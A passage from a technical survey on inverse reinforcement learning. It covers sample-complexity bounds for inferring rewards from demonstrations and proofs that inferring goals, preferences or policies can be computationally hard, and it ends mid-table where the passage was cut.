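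The proof constructs environments that are hard to tell apart. The construction starts with one state at one step, where the demonstrator always takes the same action. Every action leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability, except that one action the demonstrator doesn't take may lead to the good state slightly more often. If such an action exists, a reward that is high in the good state is feasible only when it also penalises that action. An observer who overlooks the action will therefore count some infeasible rewards as feasible.

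The good state can be worth on the order of H more than the bad one over the remaining steps. A shift of ε/H in the probability therefore changes the necessary penalty by about ε, and detecting a shift that small takes on the order of H²/ε² samples. The observer has to check every action, which contributes the factor A, and log(1/δ) comes from requiring the result to be correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The same problem can occur in any of S states and at any of H steps, which contributes another S and the third H. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the observer can pool samples from different steps, and H³ becomes H².

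The S inside the brackets comes from a second construction, in which an action can lead to many next states and slightly raises the probability of half of them while lowering the rest. The number of such patterns is exponential in S, so identifying the right one takes on the order of S times as much data. The observer has to identify it because the feasible set contains rewards under which exactly the states made more likely are valuable. With 100 states, the S term dominates, so raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% increases the bracket only from about 105 to 114.

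Earlier analyses by Metelli's group and others compared the true and estimated sets only at one chosen pair of rewards. Their bounds lack this second factor of S, which comes from requiring accuracy for every reward at once.

A simple algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It samples every state, action and step equally often and stops when its confidence bounds fall below ε. It does little more than count transitions, so computing time is not an obstacle when the environment fits in a table.

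The bounds match in how they grow, but their actual values can be far apart. For 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound with its constants is about 17 million simulator calls, while the upper bound is about 8 trillion. Both bounds are for the worst case, and Metelli and colleagues leave open how much easier a typical problem is.

### Comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning

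A simulator that can start from any state is a strong assumption. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) study an observer who has only a fixed dataset. It contains states visited by some policy, possibly the demonstrator's own, and records what the demonstrator would do in them.

They represent the feasible set by the formula for exactly optimal demonstrators, here without discounting:

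r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − (a penalty, if the demonstrator never takes a in s)

Each choice of a value function V and non-negative penalties gives one feasible reward. The observer puts estimates of the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's actions into the formula to get an estimated reward for each choice. Zhao and colleagues compare the true and estimated rewards that come from the same V and penalties. They measure the difference in value only over the states that a chosen evaluation policy visits.

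Their algorithm also subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the estimated reward, and this allowance is larger where there is less data. Without it, an agent trained on the estimate could seek out rarely seen situations whose reward was overestimated. The allowance ensures that, with high probability, the estimated reward is never above the true one. If the two also agree to within ε along an optimal policy, an agent that optimises the estimate loses at most ε under the true reward.

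For small ε, the number of recorded episodes needed is of order

H⁴ S C* log N / ε²

up to logarithmic factors. C* measures how poorly the dataset covers the evaluation policy. It is about 1 if the same policy generated the data, and about 10 if the data contain the relevant states and actions a tenth as often. Log N measures how many different value functions the estimate has to cover. For a list of 1,000 it is at most 6.9, and for all possible value functions it is roughly S.

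Zhao and colleagues note that, apart from log N, this resembles the known rate for ordinary reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, and they conclude that IRL is not much harder. That is fair for a short list of value functions, but for the full feasible set with 100 states, log N can multiply the data requirement by 100 or more. Their lower bound, of order H² S C* min(S, A)/ε², shows that most of this extra data is unavoidable when there are at least as many actions as states.

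The observer also has to find out which actions the demonstrator takes. If the demonstrator takes an action only once in 1,000 visits to a state, the observer needs about 3,000 visits for a 95% chance of seeing it. Zhao and colleagues therefore assume a minimum probability for every action the demonstrator uses. The resulting extra term in the data requirement grows only as 1/ε, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the accuracy requirement tightens.

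If the dataset consists of complete demonstrations, the evaluation policy is the demonstrator's own, and rewards stay between −1 and 1, the data requirement falls to order H³ S log N/ε². The guarantee then covers only the states the demonstrator usually visits.

In all these cases, the observer accurately learns the set of candidate rewards but cannot tell from the data which choice of V and penalties gives the demonstrator's own reward.

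### Large state spaces

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are too large to be useful for the machine with 20 switches, let alone a continuous environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning can avoid this growth in a linear environment, where the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features, because the amount of data needed then depends on d instead of the number of states.

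Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that in the worst case, any algorithm that estimates the feasible set accurately needs a number of demonstrator samples proportional to the number of states, even under a linearity assumption. This is true even if the demonstrator is deterministic and the observer can ask what it would do in any state.

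Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, give a short proof that an observer may have to check every state to identify the feasible set. The proof uses a task with one step and two actions. Its single feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so in every state the first action's reward is the same number θ and the second's is 0. If the demonstrator takes the first action everywhere, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If it takes the second action in just one state, the two actions must tie there, so θ must be 0 and the feasible set contains only the zero reward. An observer who hasn't checked that state can't tell the two cases apart.

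The dependence on the number of states disappears if the observer already knows the demonstrator's policy, including where it leads. Lazzati and colleagues then give an algorithm that needs at most on the order of

(H⁵d/ε²)(d + log(1/δ))

episodes of exploration, up to logarithmic factors. The features make it possible to learn the environment from a small sample, but they impose no pattern on the demonstrator's policy, so one state reveals nothing certain about the next.

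The result depends on requiring the demonstrator to be exactly optimal. With 2²⁰ equally likely starting states and θ = 1, a demonstrator who picks the wrong action in one state loses about a millionth of a point on average. After that one mistake, the feasible set contains only rewards under which the demonstrator cares about nothing.

Lazzati and colleagues also object that the feasible set contains a continuum of rewards, so no practical algorithm can list them all. The objection is weaker for small environments, where an algorithm can store Zhao and colleagues' formula and generate any reward in the set on request. But the formula needs an entry for every state, and it provides no way to choose among the rewards.

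### Testing one reward at a time

Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of whether a reward fits with a measure of how badly it fits. Let J*(r) be the highest expected total reward that any policy can earn under r, and J(r) what the demonstrator's policy earns. The non-compatibility of r is the shortfall

C(r) = J*(r) − J(r)

A reward is in the feasible set exactly when C(r) = 0. A small positive value means the demonstrator is nearly optimal under r. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues bound the same quantity for each of their demonstrators, but here C(r) is used to grade rewards.

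Suppose someone always eats a muffin when offered a muffin, a cake or a soup. The table shows three possible rewards and their shortfalls.

| Muffin | Cake | Soup | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes all three rewards, although the first is nearly right if the person likes muffins slightly more than cake and hates soup. The shortfall distinguishes the first reward from the second but not from the third, in which the person loves soup. Changing the measure can't fix this, because always choosing the muffin gives no evidence about how cake compares with soup.

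With this measure, IRL becomes a classification problem. The user supplies a reward and a threshold, and the algorithm answers whether the shortfall is below the threshold. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, does this in two phases. In the first, it explores the environment without looking at the demonstrations, using an existing method for collecting data that will be good enough to plan for any reward someone might name later. In the second phase it receives a reward r, and

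1. estimates J(r) by averaging the total reward that r assigns to each demonstration,
2. estimates J*(r) by planning with the exploration data, and
3. subtracts the first estimate from the second and compares the difference with the threshold.

The first step shows why the number of states no longer matters for a given reward. In a 20-step task, each demonstration's total lies between −20 and 20, so the average over 1,600 demonstrations has a standard error of at most 0.5, regardless of the number of states. A state that the demonstrator almost never visits hardly affects the average, so the observer does not need to see it.

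CATY-IRL's guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate of the shortfall is within ε of the truth for every reward under consideration simultaneously. The amounts of data that are enough for this, up to logarithmic factors, are:

| Environment | Demonstrations | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Table of states, any rewards | (H³SA/ε²) log(1/δ) | (H³SA/ε²)(S + log(1/δ)) |
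| Table of states, linear rewards | (H³d/ε²) log(1/δ) | (H³SA/ε²)(S + log(1/δ)) |
| Linear environment | (H³d/ε²) log(1/δ) | (H⁵d/ε²)(d + log(1/δ)) |

For a table of states and arbitrary rewards, Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can use substantially fewer exploration episodes. If the user has only a few candidate rewards, the S in the brackets disappears. They also prove the same lower bound for reward-free exploration, the version of ordinary reinforcement learning in which the agent explores before learning its reward. These results answer Zhao and colleagues' question more precisely. Exploring for IRL takes about as many episodes as exploring for an unknown reward, and checking one known candidate takes about as many as ordinary learning with that reward.

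CATY-IRL has a separate guarantee about computation. Each query requires solving one forward problem, and in linear environments CATY-IRL uses an efficient planning method for which the amount of computation does not depend on the number of states. The exploration data can be reused for any number of queries.

But the guarantee covers only checking a proposed reward. With 20 features and 10 possible weights for each, there are 10²⁰ rewards to test. Finding a reward that passes is trivial, since the zero reward gives every demonstrator a shortfall of zero, but no threshold can separate the demonstrator's actual reward from others with the same shortfall. Lazzati and colleagues did not test the algorithm experimentally.

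The 2025 paper extends the method to demonstrators who are not optimal. The user specifies a range [L, U] for the demonstrator's true shortfall, and a reward's non-compatibility becomes the distance from the shortfall under that reward to the range. The data requirements for estimating the environment stay the same. If L is above zero, the zero reward no longer has zero non-compatibility, so knowing that the demonstrator falls short by at least L helps rule out rewards. However, the user has to get the range from another source.

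Lazzati and colleagues also give an algorithm for observers who have a fixed dataset and cannot explore. It needs a more cautious definition of compatibility, because the dataset may not cover the actions that determine J*(r). Its data requirement is of order

(H⁴ log(1/δ)/(ε² d_min))(S + log(1/δ))

where d_min reflects how well the dataset covers the environment. If the rarest relevant state-action pair turns up once in 10,000 episodes, the requirement is 10,000 times the rest of the expression. The result applies only to environments that fit in a table.

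### One representative reward for a softmax demonstrator

For an entropy-regularised softmax demonstrator, the rewards that fit its behaviour differ only in the choice of the value function v, so a rule that fixes v gives an observer a single reward to estimate. Belomestny and colleagues choose the v that minimises the average squared reward, weighting each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator visits it.

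In the two-state example, this rule sets v(B) about 0.69 above v(A). The table compares the result with the reward for v(B) = 10, which produces the same behaviour.

| Immediate reward | Least-squares reward | Reward with v(B) = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A, switch | −0.40 | −9.22 |
| A, stay | −1.16 | −1.61 |
| B, stay | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| B, switch | −0.47 | 8.39 |

If the demonstrator's true reward is the one in the right-hand column, an observer using the rule still converges to the one in the left-hand column. With unlimited data, the observer will estimate the reward for leaving B as −0.47, when the true value is 8.39. The error bounds that follow measure the estimate's distance from the left-hand column.

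The observer first fits a policy to a record of N steps and then applies the rule to the fitted policy. Belomestny and colleagues show that the second stage does not magnify errors from the first when squared errors are averaged over the states and actions the demonstrator visits. For a policy class with about D parameters, the squared error in the reward shrinks roughly as Dτ/N, apart from an added term for how far the true policy lies outside the class. Here τ is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the demonstrator's state barely depends on where it started. If τ is 100, a record of a million steps gives about as much information as 10,000 independent observations.

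This result assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour settles into a stable long-run pattern and that every policy in the class gives each action at least some minimum probability, so that the logarithms stay bounded. The observer must also know the discount factor and the temperature. The theorem applies to an exact solution, which requires the true transition probabilities.

The squared error shrinks much more slowly if the observer assumes only that Q varies smoothly with a state of d continuous variables. The rate is then N^(−2β/(d + 2β)), up to logarithmic factors, where β measures the smoothness. With β = 1, halving the squared error takes about 4 times as much data for two variables and 64 times as much for ten. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent that holds even if the observer is told v in advance, so the slow rate comes from estimating the policy,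 not from the ambiguity of the reward.

Because observers rarely know the transition probabilities, the paper also provides an estimator that needs only data. It approximates the environment with p basis functions (simple building blocks such as polynomials) and updates its estimates one transition at a time, using a second, independent record of the demonstrator. Each update takes little computation when p is small. However, the approximation error falls only as p^(−β/d), where d is the number of variables. With β = 1 and ten variables, cutting the bound on this error tenfold takes 10¹⁰ times as many basis functions. Another part of the error bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at a discount factor γ of 0.9. The estimator is practical for a few variables, but the theorem's accuracy guarantee is weak for more.

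### Faster rates for linear rewards

Inferring a reward takes much less data when the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the min-max method for such rewards in tasks with a fixed number of steps. They bound its excess risk, which is how much worse the fitted reward explains the demonstrator's behavior than the best reward in the class does. Earlier bounds shrank as 1/√n for n trajectories, while theirs shrinks as 1/n. Cutting the bound tenfold therefore takes about 10 times as many trajectories instead of 100 times as many.

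The squared error in the weights shrinks at the same rate if each direction of error counts in proportion to the curvature of the fitting problem, meaning how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move in that direction. A preference that barely influences behaviour is therefore still hard to estimate. For example, if the squared error measured this way is 0.0001, the weights can be off by at most 0.01 in a direction with a curvature of 1, but by up to 0.1 in a direction with a curvature of 0.01.

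Their main assumption is that the curvature is positive in every direction, so any change to the weights would change behaviour. This rules out the ambiguity that the rest of the literature must handle. Using a separate weight for every state, action and step violates the assumption, because those weights can reproduce potential shaping. A few well-chosen features may satisfy it. The 1/n rate also holds only once n passes a threshold, which rises as the smallest curvature falls.

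The method doesn't require the demonstrator to visit every state. If the demonstrator's reward lies outside the class, the method still converges to the best-fitting weights. It converges to the demonstrator's own weights if the reward is in the class, the softmax model is correct, and the curvature is positive. This is the only guarantee here under which the true reward can be recovered, because the choice of features adds information that the demonstrations don't contain.

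When transitions are deterministic, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no method can improve on the rate by more than logarithmic factors. When transitions are random, the min-max method may need more trajectories than the best possible method, because randomness in the recorded transitions adds noise to its estimate. They expect maximum likelihood to avoid this inefficiency, but it requires solving a non-convex optimisation problem. When they published in May 2026, it was still an open question whether any algorithm for random transitions could use the data as efficiently as possible and also run in a reasonable time, even in an environment small enough to write out as a table.

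## Proofs that inferring goals or preferences can be computationally hard

When an environment is small enough to write out as a table, finding a reward that fits the observed behavior is usually computationally tractable, although maximum likelihood estimation with random transitions may be an exception. Most hardness proofs concern problems with short descriptions and exponentially many possible answers. Most of these proofs deal with goals, shopping preferences or policies rather than rewards, and how far they apply to IRL depends on what the observer has to produce.

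### Fitting a reward to a table

Ng and Russell's conditions for a state reward to explain a known policy are linear inequalities, so a linear program can find a reward that satisfies them. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints, and standard algorithms solve it in polynomial time. This one has one unknown per state and one inequality for each action the demonstrator rejects in each state. For the investing firm, with 400 states and 20 actions, that gives 400 unknowns and 7,600 inequalities. Setting them up takes one matrix inversion, or roughly 64 million operations.

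To avoid the zero reward, Ng and Russell have the program maximise the margin between the demonstrator's action and the next best one, minus a penalty for large rewards. Adding a few variables makes both terms linear, so the program remains easy to solve.

In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) replace the linear program with a support vector machine, which also looks for wide margins. For n states and k actions, they prove that on the order of n² log(nk) samples are enough to find a reward that makes the policy optimal under the true transition probabilities. They do not guarantee that this reward is the demonstrator's own.

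Linear programs can also measure the ambiguity. For each state, one program finds the highest reward that fits the observed behavior and another finds the lowest. When the demonstrator in the two-state environment always goes to B, the only constraint is R(B) ≥ R(A). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, four small programs show that each state's reward can be anything in that range.

### What a hardness proof has to show

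The machine with 20 switches has over a million states, so its linear program would have over a million unknowns and about 10¹² coefficients. Each extra switch quadruples the number of coefficients. In a continuous environment the program has infinitely many unknowns, and *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* replaces it with a finite approximation. The size of the linear program makes this method slow, but it doesn't rule out a faster one.

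Most such proofs use the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The standard example is 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a formula, where each clause is an "or" of at most three variables or their negations. Checking one assignment is easy, but n variables have 2ⁿ possible assignments. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP.

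NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, that is, if some problems in NP have no such algorithm. van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, described P ≠ NP as a widely endorsed conjecture. Even if it is true, NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a particular family of inputs may be easy.

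### Inferring several goals at once

Psychologists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed that people understand actions by inverting a model of planning. An observer works out how probable each action would be under each goal, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable goal. They tested three versions of this model on people who watched a figure move through a maze. In the first, the figure has one fixed goal. In the second, the goal can change, as when someone looks into a fridge, closes it and puts on a coat to go out to eat. In the third, smaller goals such as finding a bowl serve a larger one such as cooking dinner.

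Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues prove in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* that all three versions are tractable. The variables form a chain over time, and an algorithm can move along it while keeping track of only a few variables at once. The running time grows exponentially with treewidth, the technical measure of how many variables must be tracked together, but polynomially with the length of the chain. Treewidth stays below a small constant in all three models.

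Each of these models allows only one active goal variable at a time, or one goal and a subgoal. Blokpoel (2010), in a master's thesis with the same title, gives the example of a mother who watches her hungry son reject a sour apple and take a chocolate bar. She infers that he wants both to eat and to taste something sweet. To represent this, a single goal variable would need a separate value for every combination of goals, or about 10¹⁵ values for 50 yes-or-no goals.

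Blokpoel and colleagues therefore let each action depend on several goals, and prove that finding the most probable combination is NP-hard. The proof turns any 3SAT formula into a scene for the observer to interpret:

1. Each variable in the formula becomes a goal that the agent either has or lacks.
2. Each clause becomes an action that the agent takes exactly when its goals satisfy the clause.
3. The observer sees the agent take every action.

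Their example formula is (G₁ or not G₂ or not G₃) and (G₃ or G₄ or not G₅). Its five variables represent goals, and its two clauses represent actions. Each action rules out four of the 32 combinations of goals, and the remaining 24 are equally probable. An algorithm that quickly returned any of the 24 would have solved the formula. If a formula has no solution, any combination the algorithm returns will fail a quick check against the clauses.

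In this example the observer mainly lacks information, because the actions do not show which of the 24 combinations is correct. If there are enough clauses to leave only one combination, the actions determine the agent's goals with certainty, but finding them still means solving the formula. Having exactly one solution does not make 3SAT easy. Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1986 that a fast algorithm for such formulas would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

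The problem also stays NP-hard however many actions the observer sees. Blokpoel's thesis shows this by padding the construction with actions that are unrelated to any goal. The problem is still NP-hard when each goal is limited to two values, since the original construction already has this limit.

### Restrictions that make goal inference easy

Some restrictions do make goal inference easy. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, summarise the results of Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, as follows:

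| What is kept small | Is inference tractable? |
|---|---|
| Observed actions, available actions and number of goals | No |
| Observed actions, available actions and values per goal | No |
| Number of goals and values per goal | Yes |
| Uncertainty about the best explanation and values per goal | Yes |

"Tractable" here means that the running time may grow in any way with the restricted quantities, but only as a fixed power of everything else. This is why a small number of goals is not enough by itself. Five goals with 100 values each have 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ combinations, and six goals would have 100⁶, so the power is not fixed but grows with the number of goals.

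The thesis measures uncertainty as 1 − p, where p is the probability of the most probable explanation, and its worked example uses the probability of the goals given the actions. On that reading, a formula with exactly one solution has p = 1 and no uncertainty, so the claim in the last row would imply that these formulas are easy to solve, which contradicts what complexity theorists expect.

The claim does hold if p is the probability, before any observation, that the agent has those goals and takes those actions. An algorithm can then build explanations one variable at a time and discard any partial explanation whose probability falls below p. The probabilities at each stage add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/p partial explanations remain. In the one-solution construction with 50 equally likely yes-or-no goals, p is 2⁻⁵⁰, so this limit is 2⁵⁰ and the method is impractical. Goals can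 therefore be hard to infer even from conclusive evidence if they were one possibility among very many.

Zeppi and Blokpoel ask whether culture makes other people's goals easier to infer. They conclude that mechanisms such as norms, teaching and imitation could plausibly keep the number of simultaneous goals small or make behaviour less ambiguous. But every known tractability result also assumes a limit on the number of values each goal can take, and they find no cultural mechanism that clearly imposes one.

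### A cost that is linear in the number of goals

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, give a calculation that seems to point the other way. They assume an agent that plans with a limited budget, as in Sequential Inverse Plan Search. An observer that simulates this agent for every possible goal needs time of order

G × B × T

where G is the number of goals, B the planning budget per step and T the number of steps observed. With 800 goals, a budget of 100 and 20 steps, that is about 1.6 million units of search. Exact inference is linear in the number of goals.

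Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the hardness proof, because G may grow exponentially with a more natural quantity. With k independent yes-or-no goals, for example, G is 2ᵏ. Whether goal inference counts as easy therefore depends on whether the input lists all the goals or gives a short rule for generating them.

They study the problem in a game called Block Words, where an observer guesses which word an agent is spelling by stacking lettered blocks. Nine to eleven blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words. The full list is short enough for a computer to check, but probably too long for a person to consider at every move. Their algorithm instead uses the letters stacked so far to suggest a few words, then simulates the agent's planning to test them. After seeing "i" placed on "nk", it might suggest "pink". If the agent then puts "t" on top of the "p",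 the algorithm drops "pink", because that move makes the word harder to finish.

In an experiment with 100 people and 16 scenarios, this algorithm matched the distribution of human guesses slightly better than exact inference did. The average overlap was 0.33 to 0.36, depending on how many guesses the algorithm kept, compared with 0.31 for exact inference. The match was best when the algorithm kept only two guesses at a time. It was about as accurate as exact inference and used a fraction of the computation.

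The algorithm needs less computation because it uses extra information about which letters tend to go together in English. Without a dictionary, ten different blocks could form about 1.8 million eight-letter towers, and an observer could infer little from a partly built tower about which one the agent wanted. The algorithm also has no worst-case guarantee. Like the human participants, it sometimes stuck with a wrong word after misleading early moves.

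### Inferring preferences from purchases

Economists face a simpler inverse problem when they infer a shopper's preferences from purchases at different prices. This problem has no states or future consequences, so any hardness comes from the preferences themselves.

Suppose apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and a shopper buys one apple and two loaves for 5. Two apples and one loaf would have cost only 4, so the shopper apparently prefers the first basket. The prices then swap, and the shopper buys two apples and one loaf for 5, although the first basket would now have cost 4. This second purchase implies the opposite preference, so no fixed preference explains both.

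With more purchases, contradictions can form longer loops, in which a shopper's choices imply that they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Economist Sydney Afriat proved that a utility function fits the purchases if and only if there are no such loops, and showed how to construct such a function. A computer can check for loops quickly, so it is easy to find a preference that fits a perfectly consistent shopper.

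Real purchase records usually contain contradictions. *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs* (Boodaghians and Vetta, 2015) proves that finding the smallest number of purchases to delete so that the rest are consistent takes polynomial time with two goods but is NP-complete with three.

With two goods, every minimal loop consists of two purchases, so the task is to delete at least one purchase from every contradictory pair. Boodaghians and Vetta prove that the pairs always form a type of network for which this is easy. With three goods, longer loops can overlap in complicated ways, and their proof uses these loops to encode a version of 3SAT. If the number of goods can grow with the number of purchases, no fast algorithm can guarantee even an answer within a factor of 1.36 of the minimum unless P = NP.

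A similar problem arises when an observer looks for a reward that explains as many of a demonstrator's choices as possible and treats the rest as mistakes, though the theorem does not cover sequential decisions. A softmax model replaces the count of mistakes with a gradual penalty based on how improbable each choice is, which makes the fitting problem convex for one-off choices with a linear reward. The behavioural model can therefore affect how much computation inference takes, as well as what the data identify.

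Assumptions that narrow the range of possible preferences can make it harder to find preferences that fit the data. Echenique (2014), in *Testing for Separability is Hard*, studies separability, which economists assume in almost every empirical study of consumption. Preferences are separable if a shopper's ranking of one group of goods does not depend on what other goods they buy. For example, a shopper might prefer tea to coffee whatever clothes they buy. Echenique proves that deciding whether any separable preference fits a set of purchases is NP-complete, even with only nine goods. An earlier proof by Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock required the number of goods to grow with the number of purchases.

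Echenique's proof also starts from 3SAT. Each variable in the formula becomes a pair of small baskets, and the purchases don't directly reveal which one the shopper prefers. Preferring one basket stands for "true" and preferring the other for "false". For each clause, Echenique adds other goods to these baskets and chooses prices so that a preference loop appears if the clause is false. Only separability links the clauses, because it forces the shopper to rank each pair the same way whatever goods come with it, so a variable has the same truth value in every clause.

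### Finding a fit and identifying the preference

Echenique's theorem is about whether any separable preference fits the purchases, not about recovering the shopper's own. If the formula has many solutions, many separable preferences fit, and even an observer with unlimited computing power could not tell which is right. If it has exactly one, the purchases determine how the shopper ranks every pair of baskets. But an algorithm that quickly computed those rankings would solve the formula, so computing them may be infeasible even though the data determine them.

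In IRL, deciding whether any reward fits the demonstrations is often easier than recovering the demonstrator's own reward. If the demonstrator is assumed to be exactly optimal, the zero reward always fits, so the first problem is trivial, but the second can be impossible to solve.

*Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) studies a related problem in game theory, in which an observer sees how two players behave in several slightly different versions of a game and wants to infer their payoffs. In each version the players are in equilibrium, so neither would gain by deviating. When their behaviour is known, this condition is linear in the unknown payoffs, so convex optimisation can find payoffs that fit. It can also calculate the diameter of the set of all games that fit, meaning the largest distance between any two of them.

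If the diameter is small, any game in the set is close to the true one; otherwise, the observer needs more varied observations or stronger assumptions. The forward problem can be harder than this inverse one because finding even one Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is computationally hard in the worst case, whereas the observer has already seen the equilibrium.

### Imitation when no policy in the class is right

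Rohatgi and colleagues prove a computational-statistical gap for imitation learning. The learner sees trajectories of H steps and chooses a policy from a given class. Its error is the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two policies produce the same distribution of trajectories and grows as the distributions move apart.

If the demonstrator's policy belongs to the class, a standard method works well. It chooses the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable, one step at a time. Rohatgi and colleagues call it next-token prediction because language models learn to predict the next word in the same way. For a finite class, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n trajectories and does not depend on H.

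The problem changes if the class is misspecified, meaning that no policy in it matches the demonstrator exactly. The best the learner can hope for is a guarantee of the form

error ≤ C × (the error of the best policy in the class) + (a term that vanishes with more data)

The question is how small the approximation factor C can be. Suppose the best policy has an error of 0.0001 and trajectories have H = 1,000 steps. Ignoring constants, a factor of order H allows an error of 0.1, while a constant factor keeps the error near 0.0001.

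With unlimited computing time, a method called the ρ-estimator can achieve a constant factor. It compares every pair of policies by the probabilities they assign to whole trajectories, and converts the ratio of these probabilities to a score between −1 and 1 so that no single trajectory can have an outsized effect. In next-token prediction, by contrast, a policy that gives one recorded action a probability of zero has infinite loss, however well it explains everything else. The ρ-estimator has to search for the policy whose worst comparison with any rival is least bad, which is impractical for large policy classes.

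Next-token prediction can come close to a factor of order H. Rohatgi and colleagues improve its reliability by fitting policies to separate parts of the data and using the ρ-estimator to choose among them. They also prove that no method that fits one step at a time can guarantee a factor below order H in every problem, even if it knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. The ρ-estimator does guarantee a smaller factor, so the limit comes from the type of algorithm. In the proof's example, however, the best policy's error is only 2⁻ᴴ, so the result does not show that the limit matters when the policy class fits less well.

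A different fast algorithm might still do better, so Rohatgi and colleagues study the class in which each action's probability is a softmax of a weighted sum of d features. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm for this class can achieve a constant factor, or even one that grows somewhat faster than any power of log H. Their proof does not rule out a factor such as √H.

The proof assumes that a problem called learning parities with noise is computationally hard. Someone secretly picks a subset of d bit positions. Each example consists of d random bits and a label for whether the bits in those positions contain an odd number of 1s, but a fixed fraction of the labels are wrong. A number of examples roughly proportional to d is enough to determine the subset, because a wrong subset matches the labels only about half the time. But trying every subset takes 2ᵈ attempts, and the proof assumes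 that the running time of any algorithm grows similarly fast. Rohatgi and colleagues encode a problem of this kind in the demonstrator's behaviour and spread it over the H steps, so that each action on its own looks almost random.

They also show that when there are two actions, more computation can reduce the factor. Their algorithm divides each trajectory into blocks of K steps and learns each block as a unit, which gives a factor of order H/K. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed K, but its running time grows exponentially with K. The number of trajectories it uses also grows quickly with K.

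The hardness result does not apply if the learner observes the probability of each action as well as the action itself, as a small language model can when it learns from a larger one. It also does not apply when the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy, because next-token prediction is then fast and accurate.

This theorem is about policies. The same barrier would apply to an IRL algorithm if it guaranteed that the policy computed from the reward it infers would be nearly as good as the best policy in such a class, and if that policy could be computed quickly. The theorem does not address whether the inferred reward is the demonstrator's.

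### Hardness inherited from planning and exploration

Many IRL algorithms solve a planning problem for each reward they consider, so they are slow whenever planning is. Even checking one proposed reward can be hard in an environment with a short description. Suppose an agent can either quit at once for a reward of 0.5, or choose true or false for each variable of a 3SAT formula and receive 1 if the formula comes out true and 0 otherwise. If the agent quits, this reward explains its behaviour exactly when the formula has no solution, so an algorithm that could always check the fit quickly could also solve 3SAT quickly.

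The difficulty applies to the demonstrator too. An exactly optimal agent in that environment would have to know whether the formula has a solution. Some cognitive scientists reply that people need only behave as if they performed such calculations. Van Rooij and colleagues examine five interpretations of "as if" and conclude that none avoids the problem.

Some IRL algorithms have to explore an unknown environment, which can also be computationally hard. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) studies environments where the agent receives complex observations, such as images, that depend on a small number of hidden states. The number of trials needed to explore them grows only modestly, but the known general algorithms take time proportional to the number of possible rules for decoding the images. If the rules are neural networks, that number is exponential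 in the size of the network.

Golowich and colleagues prove that exploration can take far longer than ordinary prediction from the same kind of observations. For any fixed power of the problem's size, they construct environments where the ratio between the two running times exceeds that power. The proof uses a variant of the assumption about noisy parities. Algorithms such as CATY-IRL that begin by exploring for any reward that might come up later would be this slow in such environments. An observer who already has a dataset covering the environment would not need to explore.

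### A reward that the data determine but a computer may not find

None of these theorems proves a computational-statistical gap for recovering a reward from demonstrations. A constructed example illustrates how one could arise. It uses a one-way permutation, a function F that maps n-bit strings one-to-one to n-bit strings. F is easy to compute, but no polynomial-time algorithm can reverse it for more than a negligible share of strings.

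An environment has two regions with n states each and two actions, 0 and 1, in every state. A hidden string θ determines which action in each state earns a reward of 1, and the other action earns 0. In the i-th state of region one, the rewarded action is the i-th bit of F(θ), and in the i-th state of region two it is the i-th bit of θ. The observer knows F and this rule, but not θ, and watches an optimal demonstrator visit every state in region one.

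For a small example, let F(θ) be the remainder when 2^θ is divided by 11, for θ from 1 to 10, with every number written in four bits. In region one the demonstrator chooses 0, 0, 1, 1, which is the number 3. The only θ with F(θ) = 3 is 8 (2⁸ = 256 = 23 × 11 + 3), so the rewarded actions in region two are 1, 0, 0, 0. Finding θ here takes at most ten trials, but the number of candidates doubles with each extra bit. Cryptographers have long relied on the difficulty of the same calculation with carefully chosen primes hundreds of digits long, although a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly.

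The n observed actions determine F(θ), and only one θ matches it, so the whole reward is statistically identifiable from a very short record. But an algorithm that could reliably output the rewards for region two would invert F, so the reward is not computationally identifiable under the working definition.

The answer changes if the observer knows less or needs less:

| What the observer wants | What limits it |
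|---|---|
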